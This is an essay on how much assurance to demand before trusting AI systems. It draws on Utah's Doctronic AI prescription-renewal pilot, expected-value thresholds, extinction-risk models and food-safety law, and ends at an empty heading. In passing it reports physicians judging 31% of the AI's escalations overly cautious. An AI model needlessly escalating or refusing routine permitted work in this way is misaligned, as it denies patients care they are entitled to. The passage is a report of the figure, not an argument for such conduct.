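# How much assurance to demand before trusting an AI system

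## What it means to demand assurance

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated claim about a system's safety. Engineers developed its methods for aircraft, nuclear plants and railways, where a failure can kill many people and nobody can show that the risk is zero. AI systems now raise the same problem. Anyone deciding whether to rely on one must choose how much risk to accept and how well they need to know the risk beforehand.

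Utah has had to make this choice about repeat prescriptions. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah can waive some of its own rules so that a company can try out an AI product. In January 2026 it let Doctronic, an AI service, start renewing prescriptions for residents. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The system may extend a licensed provider's existing prescription for up to 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

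The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces physician review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic describes the first two counts as separate for each group of medicines. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

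The decision is whether the AI may send a renewal that no physician has approved. The agreement lists measures to track, including the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of them. It sets the amount of checking physicians do at 250 patients, but doesn't specify what they must find before the AI can send renewals without their approval.

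### Rate, confidence and severity

Safety engineers describe risk by how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. They also distinguish the risk before any safeguards from residual risk, which remains after all of them, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Doctronic's residual risk is the risk of harm that gets past all its safeguards, which include the limited list of drugs, an identity check, a comparison with the dispensing records held by the Surescripts network, and the pharmacist's power to send any renewal to a physician.

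Confidence is how sure the evidence makes us that the true failure rate is below the claimed one. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have spent decades on the assurance of critical systems such as flight controls, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that an assurance argument should establish both how safe the system is and how confident we can be in that assessment. They take 95% confidence to mean that we should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. If either safety or confidence is too low for the severity of the hazard, the engineers may have to change the design.

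People can easily confuse a system's reliability with their confidence in it. For example, "99% safe" might mean that a system fails once in a hundred tasks, or that someone is 99% sure it meets a much stricter target.

In the first five months of Utah's prescription refill pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Counting a second physician's opinion, the figure rose to 97%. These rates of agreement don't convert directly into rates of failure. A physician who asks for more information has disagreed without showing that the renewal would do harm, while two physicians may both approve a drug because neither has seen a recent blood test. Nonalgorithmic reports that by the end of September there were 13 renewals with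 safety concerns where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. That count is closer to a measure of failure, but turning it into a rate requires a denominator. Thirteen is more than 2% of the renewals the AI completed, which numbered fewer than 600, and about 0.6% of all 2,317 requests. The right denominator depends on which cases the physicians reviewed.

The reviewers in the first five months were the company's own physicians, and the sample was small. Even if they had found no serious error in 250 renewals, that record would rule out, at 95% confidence, only true error rates above about 1.2%, or one in 83. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 by counting alone, they would need about 30,000 renewals in a row without a serious error. These calculations also assume that the reviewers catch the errors and that later patients resemble the earlier ones. Doubt about either assumption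 lowers confidence in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, however many renewals are counted.

The state has somewhat more evidence about how severe the errors are. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had graded the cases where its system and the clinicians disagreed, and none ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk". This evidence is useful, but a few months of mild errors can't establish how often a grave one would occur.

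A complete standard has to state an error rate, a confidence level, and the severity of the errors it covers. For example, it might require fewer than one serious but reversible error in 10,000 tasks, at 95% confidence. Without the rate, "95% confident that it is safe" has no definite meaning. Without the confidence level, a company could claim to meet the standard after a short run of good luck. Without the severity, the standard would treat a prescription renewal that causes a passing rash like one that causes a bleed in the brain. For irreversible errors, a regulator would want a lower rate, higher confidence, or both.

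The number of tasks matters too. At a rate of one serious error in 10,000, Utah's 2,317 requests would most likely contain none, but a million renewals would contain about a hundred. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale, so a standard for each task may also need a limit on total errors.

The figure of one in 10,000 is only an illustration. An actual acceptance threshold, the highest probability of failure at which people may still use the system, depends on how much harm would come from trusting a system that fails (false acceptance) and from rejecting a sound one (false refusal). False refusal can do harm because patients may miss out on help with their medicines. Utah's officials cite estimates that link about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The same trade-off applies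 to each request in the pilot. Fierce Healthcare reports that when the AI passed cases to physicians on clinical grounds, the physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

### Safety and assurance, trust and reliance

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Safety in this sense is a fact about the world, while assurance concerns what people have good reason to believe about that fact. Either can exist without the other. Doctronic may have been safe enough to work alone on its first day, when nobody had the evidence to show it. A system can also fail despite extensive evidence of its safety, because the evidence addressed the wrong hazard. Demanding assurance therefore means requiring the people who build or run a system to give reasons that others can examine. A good outcome so far does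 not meet that requirement.

Reliance and trust differ in a similar way. People rely on a system when they arrange things so that a good outcome depends on it working. They trust it when they are ready to rely on it without checking, expecting it to do what is needed. A patient with no doctor nearby may rely on Doctronic while doubting it. A physician may come to trust its judgement and still sign every renewal because the agreement requires it. When physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, patients immediately rely on the AI far more, but whether anyone should trust it more then depends on the evidence.

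People can rely on a system while trusting its AI component very little. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), develops this approach. Engineers surround the AI with "guards", simpler components that check its output or block it, and base the case for safety mainly on those. The other approach is to seek assurance about the AI's own behaviour. Most real designs, including Utah's, combine the two. Utah's hard stop against controlled substances doesn't depend on the AI's clinical judgement. But a list of forbidden drugs can't catch a permitted drug that no longer suits the patient. In those cases, once the physicians have stepped back, safety depends largely on the AI's own judgement.

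### Zero risk and residual risk

A zero-risk standard forbids something if it carries any risk of a given harm, while a residual-risk standard permits it once the remaining risk is low enough. Habli's definition sets a residual-risk standard because it requires only freedom from unacceptable risk. Habli's reason is that people can rarely avoid harm altogether.

People who object to an AI system often don't make clear which standard they are applying. In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for a halt to the pilot. Perrone reports that they cited the risks of automatically renewing medicines that can have side effects or drug interactions. If they were demanding zero risk, physicians couldn't renew prescriptions either, since nearly every medicine has side effects. Their objection is much stronger if they meant that the safeguards leave too much residual risk, but then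 someone has to say how much is acceptable.

Residual-risk rules usually take one of three forms.

Some industries express the assurance they demand as a fixed number. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This number comes from regulators' requirement that such failures be so unlikely that nobody would expect one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives roughly the one-in-a-billion rate. The British nuclear industry considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable.

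**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** is a rule that requires the operator to keep reducing risk until the next safeguard would cost grossly more than the safety it adds is worth. British regulators apply it to risks between the two nuclear limits. Unlike a fixed number, ALARP gives the operator a reason to improve a system that already meets the required level, but it leaves the meaning of "reasonably" to judgement.

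Utah officials reasoned similarly in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). They considered barring Doctronic's AI from renewing prescriptions unless it could retrieve the patient's full medical record or the patient first had a video visit. They judged that this would improve safety only modestly, because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. They also judged that it would greatly reduce access, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. So they recommended that Doctronic encourage these steps without requiring them. Their premise about the drug list is weak, because in the same memorandum they proposed requiring laboratory results for several drugs still on it, including the blood thinner apixaban.

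**At least as good as what exists (GAMAB).** GAMAB stands for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a principle of European transport regulation under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Utah's memorandum also uses this form of argument. Pharmacists in most states can already issue some refills based on dispensing history alone, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review, so, by this argument, requiring the AI to have full records would hold it to a standard that several ordinary channels do not meet. The officials then conceded much of the counterargument, acknowledging that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency physician can examine the patient, and that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

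A GAMAB argument depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Habli doubts that clinicians' past performance is always the right benchmark for clinical AI, since it may not carry over to new situations. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each AI developer compares a new model only with its own last model or a competitor's, each increase in risk can look small while the total climbs.

With all three forms, someone still has to decide what is acceptable, and to whom. Habli treats this as a social question that the people who bear the risk should help settle. In Utah, a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the program. According to Perrone, the head of the medical licensing board learned of its launch from the news.

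### Safety depends on the setting

Each of these standards applies to a system operating in a particular environment. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on this because the hazards lie in the environment, and analyzing the mechanism alone will not find them. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show why software needs to be assessed in this context. The aircraft's designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor that fed MCAS, an automatic flight-control function. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the failures of modern aircraft to similar mistakes in working out what the system must do to be safe, and none to code that departed from its specification.

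The same holds for an AI that renews prescriptions. Even with the same model and error rate, the danger depends on the drug. Utah's officials proposed removing flecainide, a medicine for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For apixaban, they proposed questions about bleeding before every refill and a physician visit at about 90 days. The danger also depends on the user. According to the state's status page, outside testers found potential weaknesses under deliberate attack, while officials judged harm to typical users unlikely. The data available to the system matters too. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" and found nothing in the public materials to show that Doctronic had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes.

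Evidence from one setting may therefore be of little use in another. In its application to the state, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Urgent-care patients mostly have a new complaint that they can describe. But whether to renew a prescription often depends on what has changed since the last visit, such as declining kidney function, which the patient may not know about.

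General-purpose models make the difficulty worse, since their developers sell them for uses that nobody has listed yet. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the people who build particular applications must do much of the hazard analysis. Habli adds that those people often lack the access to the model and its training data that they would need to estimate the likelihood of harm. Nobody can judge whether a model is safe until someone specifies its task, its users and the safeguards around it. Utah has specified these for prescription renewals. For that system, as for any other, the remaining questions are which standard it should have to meet and what evidence could show that it does.

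## Working out a threshold from the costs of error

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a system can set the acceptance threshold by comparing what people gain if the system is sound with what they lose if it isn't. Call the gain B, the loss L, and the probability that the system is unsound p. Relying on the system then has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL. Refusing it has a value of zero, because B and L both measure the difference from doing without it. Relying on it is the better choice when (1 − p)B is larger than pL, which rearranges to:

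p < B/(B + L)

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, did the same kind of calculation for a skater looking at a frozen lake. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, B equals L and the threshold is 50%. A skater who thinks the ice has an 80% chance of holding should try it. If the water is deep enough to drown in, L is far larger and the same skater should stay on the shore.

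The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. When L is 99 times B, the threshold is one in 100. Criminal law's ten-to-one ratio of guilty people acquitted to innocent people convicted is a judgement about the same kind of trade-off.

### Two prescriptions

The rule also works for single tasks, with p as the chance that the AI gets one task wrong. For example, an AI might renew prescriptions for an allergy tablet and for the blood thinner apixaban. If a correct renewal of either drug does the patient 1 unit of good, and a wrong renewal of the allergy tablet does 20 units of harm, the threshold for the allergy tablet is 1/21, or 4.8%. A wrong renewal of apixaban could cause a bleed in the brain. If the average harm from a wrong renewal is 10,000 units, the threshold is about one in 10,000. These figures are invented, but they show how the same software could be good enough to renew one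 drug and far too unreliable to renew the other.

The apixaban figure is probably too strict, because it is based only on the convenience of a correct renewal, and a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. If some patients would otherwise go without the drug, a correct renewal might be worth 10 units, which would raise the threshold to about one in 1,000. If a physician would have renewed the drug the same afternoon anyway, B shrinks again.

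L falls when someone can undo a failure. Suppose a pharmacist catches 90% of the wrong apixaban renewals before the patient takes a tablet, and each caught error still causes a loss of 5 units. The average loss drops from 10,000 units to about 1,005, and with B at 10 the threshold rises to about 1%. Being able to withdraw the whole system also lowers L, but only for errors that people notice. If a fault causes harm unnoticed for a year, switching the system off afterwards prevents very little of the loss.

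The option to wait can move the threshold much further. Suppose a regulator sees a 3% chance that a new AI service has a hidden defect, and puts B at 1 and L at 20. The 3% is below the 4.8% threshold, so the basic rule favours approval, with an expected value of 0.97 − 0.6, or 0.37. If a trial would reveal any defect and the delay would use up 5% of the benefit, running the trial first is worth 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92, because the regulator keeps 95% of the benefit if the service is sound and loses nothing if it is defective.

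With the trial available, immediate approval gains only the avoided delay, which is worth 0.05. Replacing B with 0.05 gives a threshold for immediate approval of about 0.25%. The threshold rises to about 0.5% if the trial would catch only half of the defective services, and returns to 4.8% if waiting would bring no new evidence. Someone who says "not yet" may therefore accept the same final level of risk as someone who says "yes", and disagree only about what another few months would reveal.

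### Who should weigh the costs

The idea that standards of evidence depend on the costs of error comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) noted that no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the claim that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

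Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the idea to studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Toxicologists compare cancer rates in dosed and undosed animals. If they require a larger difference before they blame the chemical, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. In a given experiment they can reduce one error only by increasing the other, so they should consider the consequences of each for the public. To reduce both, they need more animals or a better test.

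Jeffrey thought that this gave scientists the wrong job. The same evidence about a batch of polio vaccine might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, and a scientist can't tell from the statement "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" which use is intended. He concluded that scientists should report a probability and leave the decision to others. The rule above fits this division of labour well, because p comes from the evidence, while B and L come from whoever bears the consequences of the decision.

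Rudner had already considered the objection that scientists can avoid value judgements by reporting probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has made a value judgement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, because they have to communicate results in a form policymakers can use.

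Douglas has the more practical reply. Researchers make choices that could be wrong long before they have a probability to report, including which method to trust and how to classify a borderline result. The people who make the final decision never see most of these choices. In the Utah prescription pilot, for example, someone must decide whether a physician's request for more information counts as an AI error. Counting such requests as harmless lowers the failure rate before any regulator sees it. Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good one, and I think most evaluators would agree, but it works only if evaluators publish how they counted the doubtful cases.

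### When the loss is a catastrophe

As L grows, the threshold approaches zero. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as the benefit is good, the threshold is about one in a million, and treating L as infinite means accepting no risk at all. People should also require less proof before taking a danger that large seriously, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues. But refusing a technology can also lead to deaths, and a large enough B raises the threshold again.

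In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses an economic model to weigh the benefits of advanced AI against the risk of human extinction. In its simplest version, using the AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones says the extinction figure is made up to illustrate the trade-off. By the usual estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so on these numbers society should use the AI.

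As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from another year's risk has then also reached 10% of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. With γ at 1, people gain the same amount of wellbeing from each doubling of consumption. They should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss starts at 12%, so they shouldn't use the AI at all.

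Jones also modelled a single gamble, in which humanity either dies out at once or enjoys the benefits of AI from then on. The cut-off is 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is the value of the future without AI and U₁ is its value with AI that works. This equals B/(B + L), since the gain B is U₁ − U₀ and the loss L is U₀. The table gives the cut-offs when the world without AI has 2% growth and a 1% annual death rate.

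| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, wellbeing from consumption has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth isn't worth much extra risk. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, so halving the death rate raises the cut-off from 4.9% to 29%. When Jones gave more weight to the distant future, the cut-off fell towards zero without longer lives, because every future generation is at stake. With the death rate halved, it rose above 90%, because those generations would live longer too.

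One assumption about medicine can move the answer from near zero to 90%, so the answer is no use as a regulatory limit, and Jones doesn't offer it as one. The models leave out spending on safety and the option of delay. Houlden, who extended Jones's model to include pauses, reported in a 2025 correction that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about extinction risks, focuses on the harm of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years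 left. Launching it now would then raise their average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. In the rule's terms, B is 1,360 years and L is 40.

That number depends on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives and how much people discount future years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be one third. If people discounted future years at 3% a year, the paper's middle setting, the cut-off would be about 44% even with the 1,400 years.

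The 97% threshold also depends on the assumption that the only alternative is never to launch. In Bostrom's next model, ordinary causes kill 2.5% of people a year while safety work steadily reduces the risk of launching. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in that risk outweighs the deaths during the delay. His formula implies that developers should wait until the risk falls to about 19% if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, or to about 3.4% if it removes half. Starting from a 50% risk, the waits are 9.4 and 3.9 years. The prospect of quick progress on safety therefore lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to under 4%, even without giving any weight to future generations or to people's dislike of gambling.

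Bostrom finally adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. The tests are only worth running if decision-makers will let the results change what they do. Bostrom loosely summarises the practical approach as moving quickly towards the capability and being ready to pause before full deployment, though he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into military programmes.

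### Consent, future people and who bears the risk

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that developers have no right to gamble with other people's lives. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing you and the two relatives beside you. Under the B/(B + L) rule, you should refuse, since five minutes against three lifetimes gives a threshold below one in a million. Unlike the taxi driver, AI developers don't ask the people whose lives they risk.

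In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never discusses consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that we impose risks of death on each other all the time, for example by driving to work. This refutes the claim that nobody may ever risk another person's life without permission, but it is a much weaker objection to requiring a majority. Drivers impose small risks on one another under traffic laws that they can vote to change, whereas a few companies would be choosing a large risk for everyone.

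Häggström also doubts that people value long life in the way the model assumes. He suspects most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. If so, they value the extra centuries at less than about a hundredth of the life they already have. Bostrom includes a version in which each added year is worth less than the one before, and finds somewhat longer waits. But the curve for that decline comes from studies of ordinary health choices, and I doubt anyone knows what shape it has at 1,000 years.

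Leaving out future people matters more. If L includes everyone who might otherwise live, it is far larger than the 40 years that each living person stands to lose, and almost any reduction in extinction risk justifies a delay. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that, by the paper's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another had objected to the focus on existing people, and Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, but that it might be one component of a more plausible, complex one. That is a fair answer for a philosophy paper, but it also means that nobody should quote the 97% as an acceptable level of risk.

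Even among the living, the harms and benefits fall on different people. Bostrom notes that the old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, and that the young and comfortable lose less by waiting. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. The people closest to the decision may therefore accept more risk than the people they decide for would.

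Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and that view would imply a lower cut-off.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

All of these calculations need a value for p, and for catastrophes experts sometimes offer very small ones. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why we shouldn't take them at face value. If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. The full probability has to allow for a flaw:

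P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about 1.001 in a million, roughly a thousand times the report's figure.

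A smaller probability in the report would barely change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. With that figure and the same two one-in-a-thousand assumptions, the total would still be one in a million.

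One flaw per thousand arguments is, if anything, an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may have a lower error rate, but its arguments can be flawed too. An analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, but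 it depended on a new argument that could also be wrong.

Doubt about an argument that a risk is one in a billion almost always raises the estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

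An extra risk of one in a million makes little difference when the threshold is 5%, but it matters when L is a million times B and the threshold is itself one in a million. A single argument with the flaw rates above can't quite meet that standard, however low its estimate of the risk. With a second argument that fails independently of the first, both would fail only once in a million cases, and the total risk would fall to about two in a billion. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach, with separate arguments that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to behave dangerously, and that old stars would already have shown the damage. Two sets of AI tests aren't independent in this way if both assume that the system behaves the same in testing as in use. Developers can also add safeguards that would still work if the argument were wrong,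 which reduces the chance that a flawed argument leads to catastrophe.

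## Zero-risk rules and what the public will accept

Since 1958, American law has tried to accept no risk of cancer from food additives. The Delaney Clause forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or large the benefit.

Delaney was reacting to an FDA decision to allow small amounts of Aramite, a cancer-causing pesticide, in food. "That door should be slammed shut and locked," he told Congress, as quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a later ruling on the clause. Scientists had testified that nobody could identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, which left a total ban as the only safe course. The House committee's bill still lacked the clause in late July 1958. According to the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the committee added it in the two weeks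 before the floor debate, apparently because it badly wanted Delaney's support. In 1960 Congress passed a nearly identical ban for colour additives.

### How the Delaney Clause worked out

The clause's supporters expected it to affect only a few chemicals. But *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988) explains that until 1955, chemists usually reported any pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. By the 1980s they could often measure parts per trillion. When FDA researchers tested 120 foods between 1980 and 1982, they found residues of 60 chemicals, 39 of which the methods of 1955 would probably have missed. Toxicologists were also finding more carcinogens. As a result, far more food contained something that the law might forbid, though the food was not necessarily any more dangerous.

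Even so, by 1988 the FDA had relied on the clause only four times. The ban takes effect once officials find that an additive "induces cancer", so they exercised their judgement earlier, in making that finding. They had a good deal of freedom to decide, for example, which tests were appropriate and whether benign tumours counted. Merrill, a former chief counsel of the FDA, reports that some observers thought the agency slow to call any additive a carcinogen.

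In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after Canadian studies found that large amounts caused cancer in rats. American Heritage recounts that officials said they had no choice. But saccharin was popular, and particularly useful to diabetics, so Congress passed an 18-month moratorium on the ban and then kept renewing it. Products with saccharin carried a warning label instead. In 2000, federal health officials took saccharin off their list of suspected carcinogens.

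The FDA next tried to make an exception for trivial risks. In 1986 it approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Its scientific panel put the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. For comparison, eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural toxin, every 250 days carries a risk of about one in a million. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the dyes' risks were trivial but ruled, "with some reluctance", that the clause still barred them. The court also recognized that the ban could make people less safe. Because the absolute rule covers only cancer, a manufacturer who can't use a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk may switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other toxic effect.

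The Delaney Clause had a similarly odd effect on pesticides. Regulators could allow a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops if its benefits outweighed its risks, but the clause applied if processing concentrated the residue above the level allowed on the raw crop. It could therefore bar one pesticide while a more dangerous one stayed legal because it didn't concentrate. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to exempt negligible risks. It generally defined these as one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. In *Les v. Reilly* the Ninth Circuit rejected the exemption for four pesticides and left any change to Congress. In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause's reach, according to *The Consequences of Consensus*, Cross's critical account of the new law. Regulators now ask whether there is "a reasonable certainty that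 no harm will result", which is a residual-risk standard.

The clause still covers other additives. In 1990 the FDA refused to approve the dye Red No. 3 for cosmetics because it caused cancer in rats, but allowed it in sweets and cakes for another 35 years (Devine News, *FDA revoked authorization for Red Dye No. 3 this year*). In January 2025, after campaigners petitioned it to apply the clause, the FDA (2025) also revoked approval for food and medicines taken by mouth. It said in the same notice that the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that doesn't occur in humans, and that the evidence doesn't support claims of a risk to people. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to change their recipes.

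### The Benzene case

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once treated workplace carcinogens in much the same way. Unless someone proved otherwise, it assumed that no level of exposure was safe and set the limit as low as industry could manage. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, a chemical in petrol and solvents that causes leukaemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million to 1.

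In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people would call driving or breathing city air unsafe. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that the existing one probably left workers facing a significant risk. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might be. Three other justices joined him on the meaning of "safe", one short of a majority. William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the limit because he thought Congress had given OSHA too much power without guidance.

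An industry witness had estimated that exposure at the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, a risk of about one in 2,000 per worker over a 45-year working life. That is half the level in Stevens's example of a risk that might be significant. OSHA could have argued that the risk was still too high, but it refused to rely on the estimate because it thought no exposure was safe and nobody could measure the benefit of a lower limit precisely. OSHA later did a full risk assessment, and in 1987 it set the limit at 1 part per million again. Requiring regulators to quantify the risk had left workers under the weaker limit for most of a decade.

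### When a zero-risk rule makes sense

That delay is one of the best arguments for zero-risk rules. If regulators must measure a risk before they can act, people stay exposed in the meantime. Under the Delaney Clause, the FDA needs only a yes-or-no finding, and any doubt about the dose counts against the manufacturer.

A flat ban is also harder to undo by lobbying. A congressional committee found that FDA staff and the commissioner were at first unwilling to use the trivial-risk argument for the two dyes, and Merrill notes that the White House budget office seems to have played a significant part in the decision. The Justice Department reportedly insisted that the commissioner withdraw his statements that the dyes induced cancer. The wording of the clause gave the judges a clear reason to overrule the decision. With a vaguer standard, they would probably have deferred to the agency. Congress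 can still suspend its own rule, as it did with the saccharin moratorium, but it has to do so openly.

A ban does little harm when the thing it forbids has little value. Delaney told colleagues that food colours had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". Under the B/(B + L) rule, a benefit near zero gives a threshold near zero, so a ban on carcinogenic dyes can come close to what weighing benefits against harms would recommend. With a ban, officials also don't have to rely on estimates such as one in 19 billion, which scientists extrapolated from animals given large doses. As Ord and colleagues would point out, the chance that the extrapolation is wrong is far larger than the risk it yields.

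These arguments are much weaker for a product that people value and can't easily replace, as saccharin was in 1977. They are weaker still for general-purpose AI models, which all make some harmful errors, so a zero-risk rule would ban them all. But a zero-risk rule can work for a narrow use, such as Utah's hard stop on controlled substances. Patients lose little because they can still ask a physician, and an inspector can check compliance without estimating anything.

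### What people prefer when they choose

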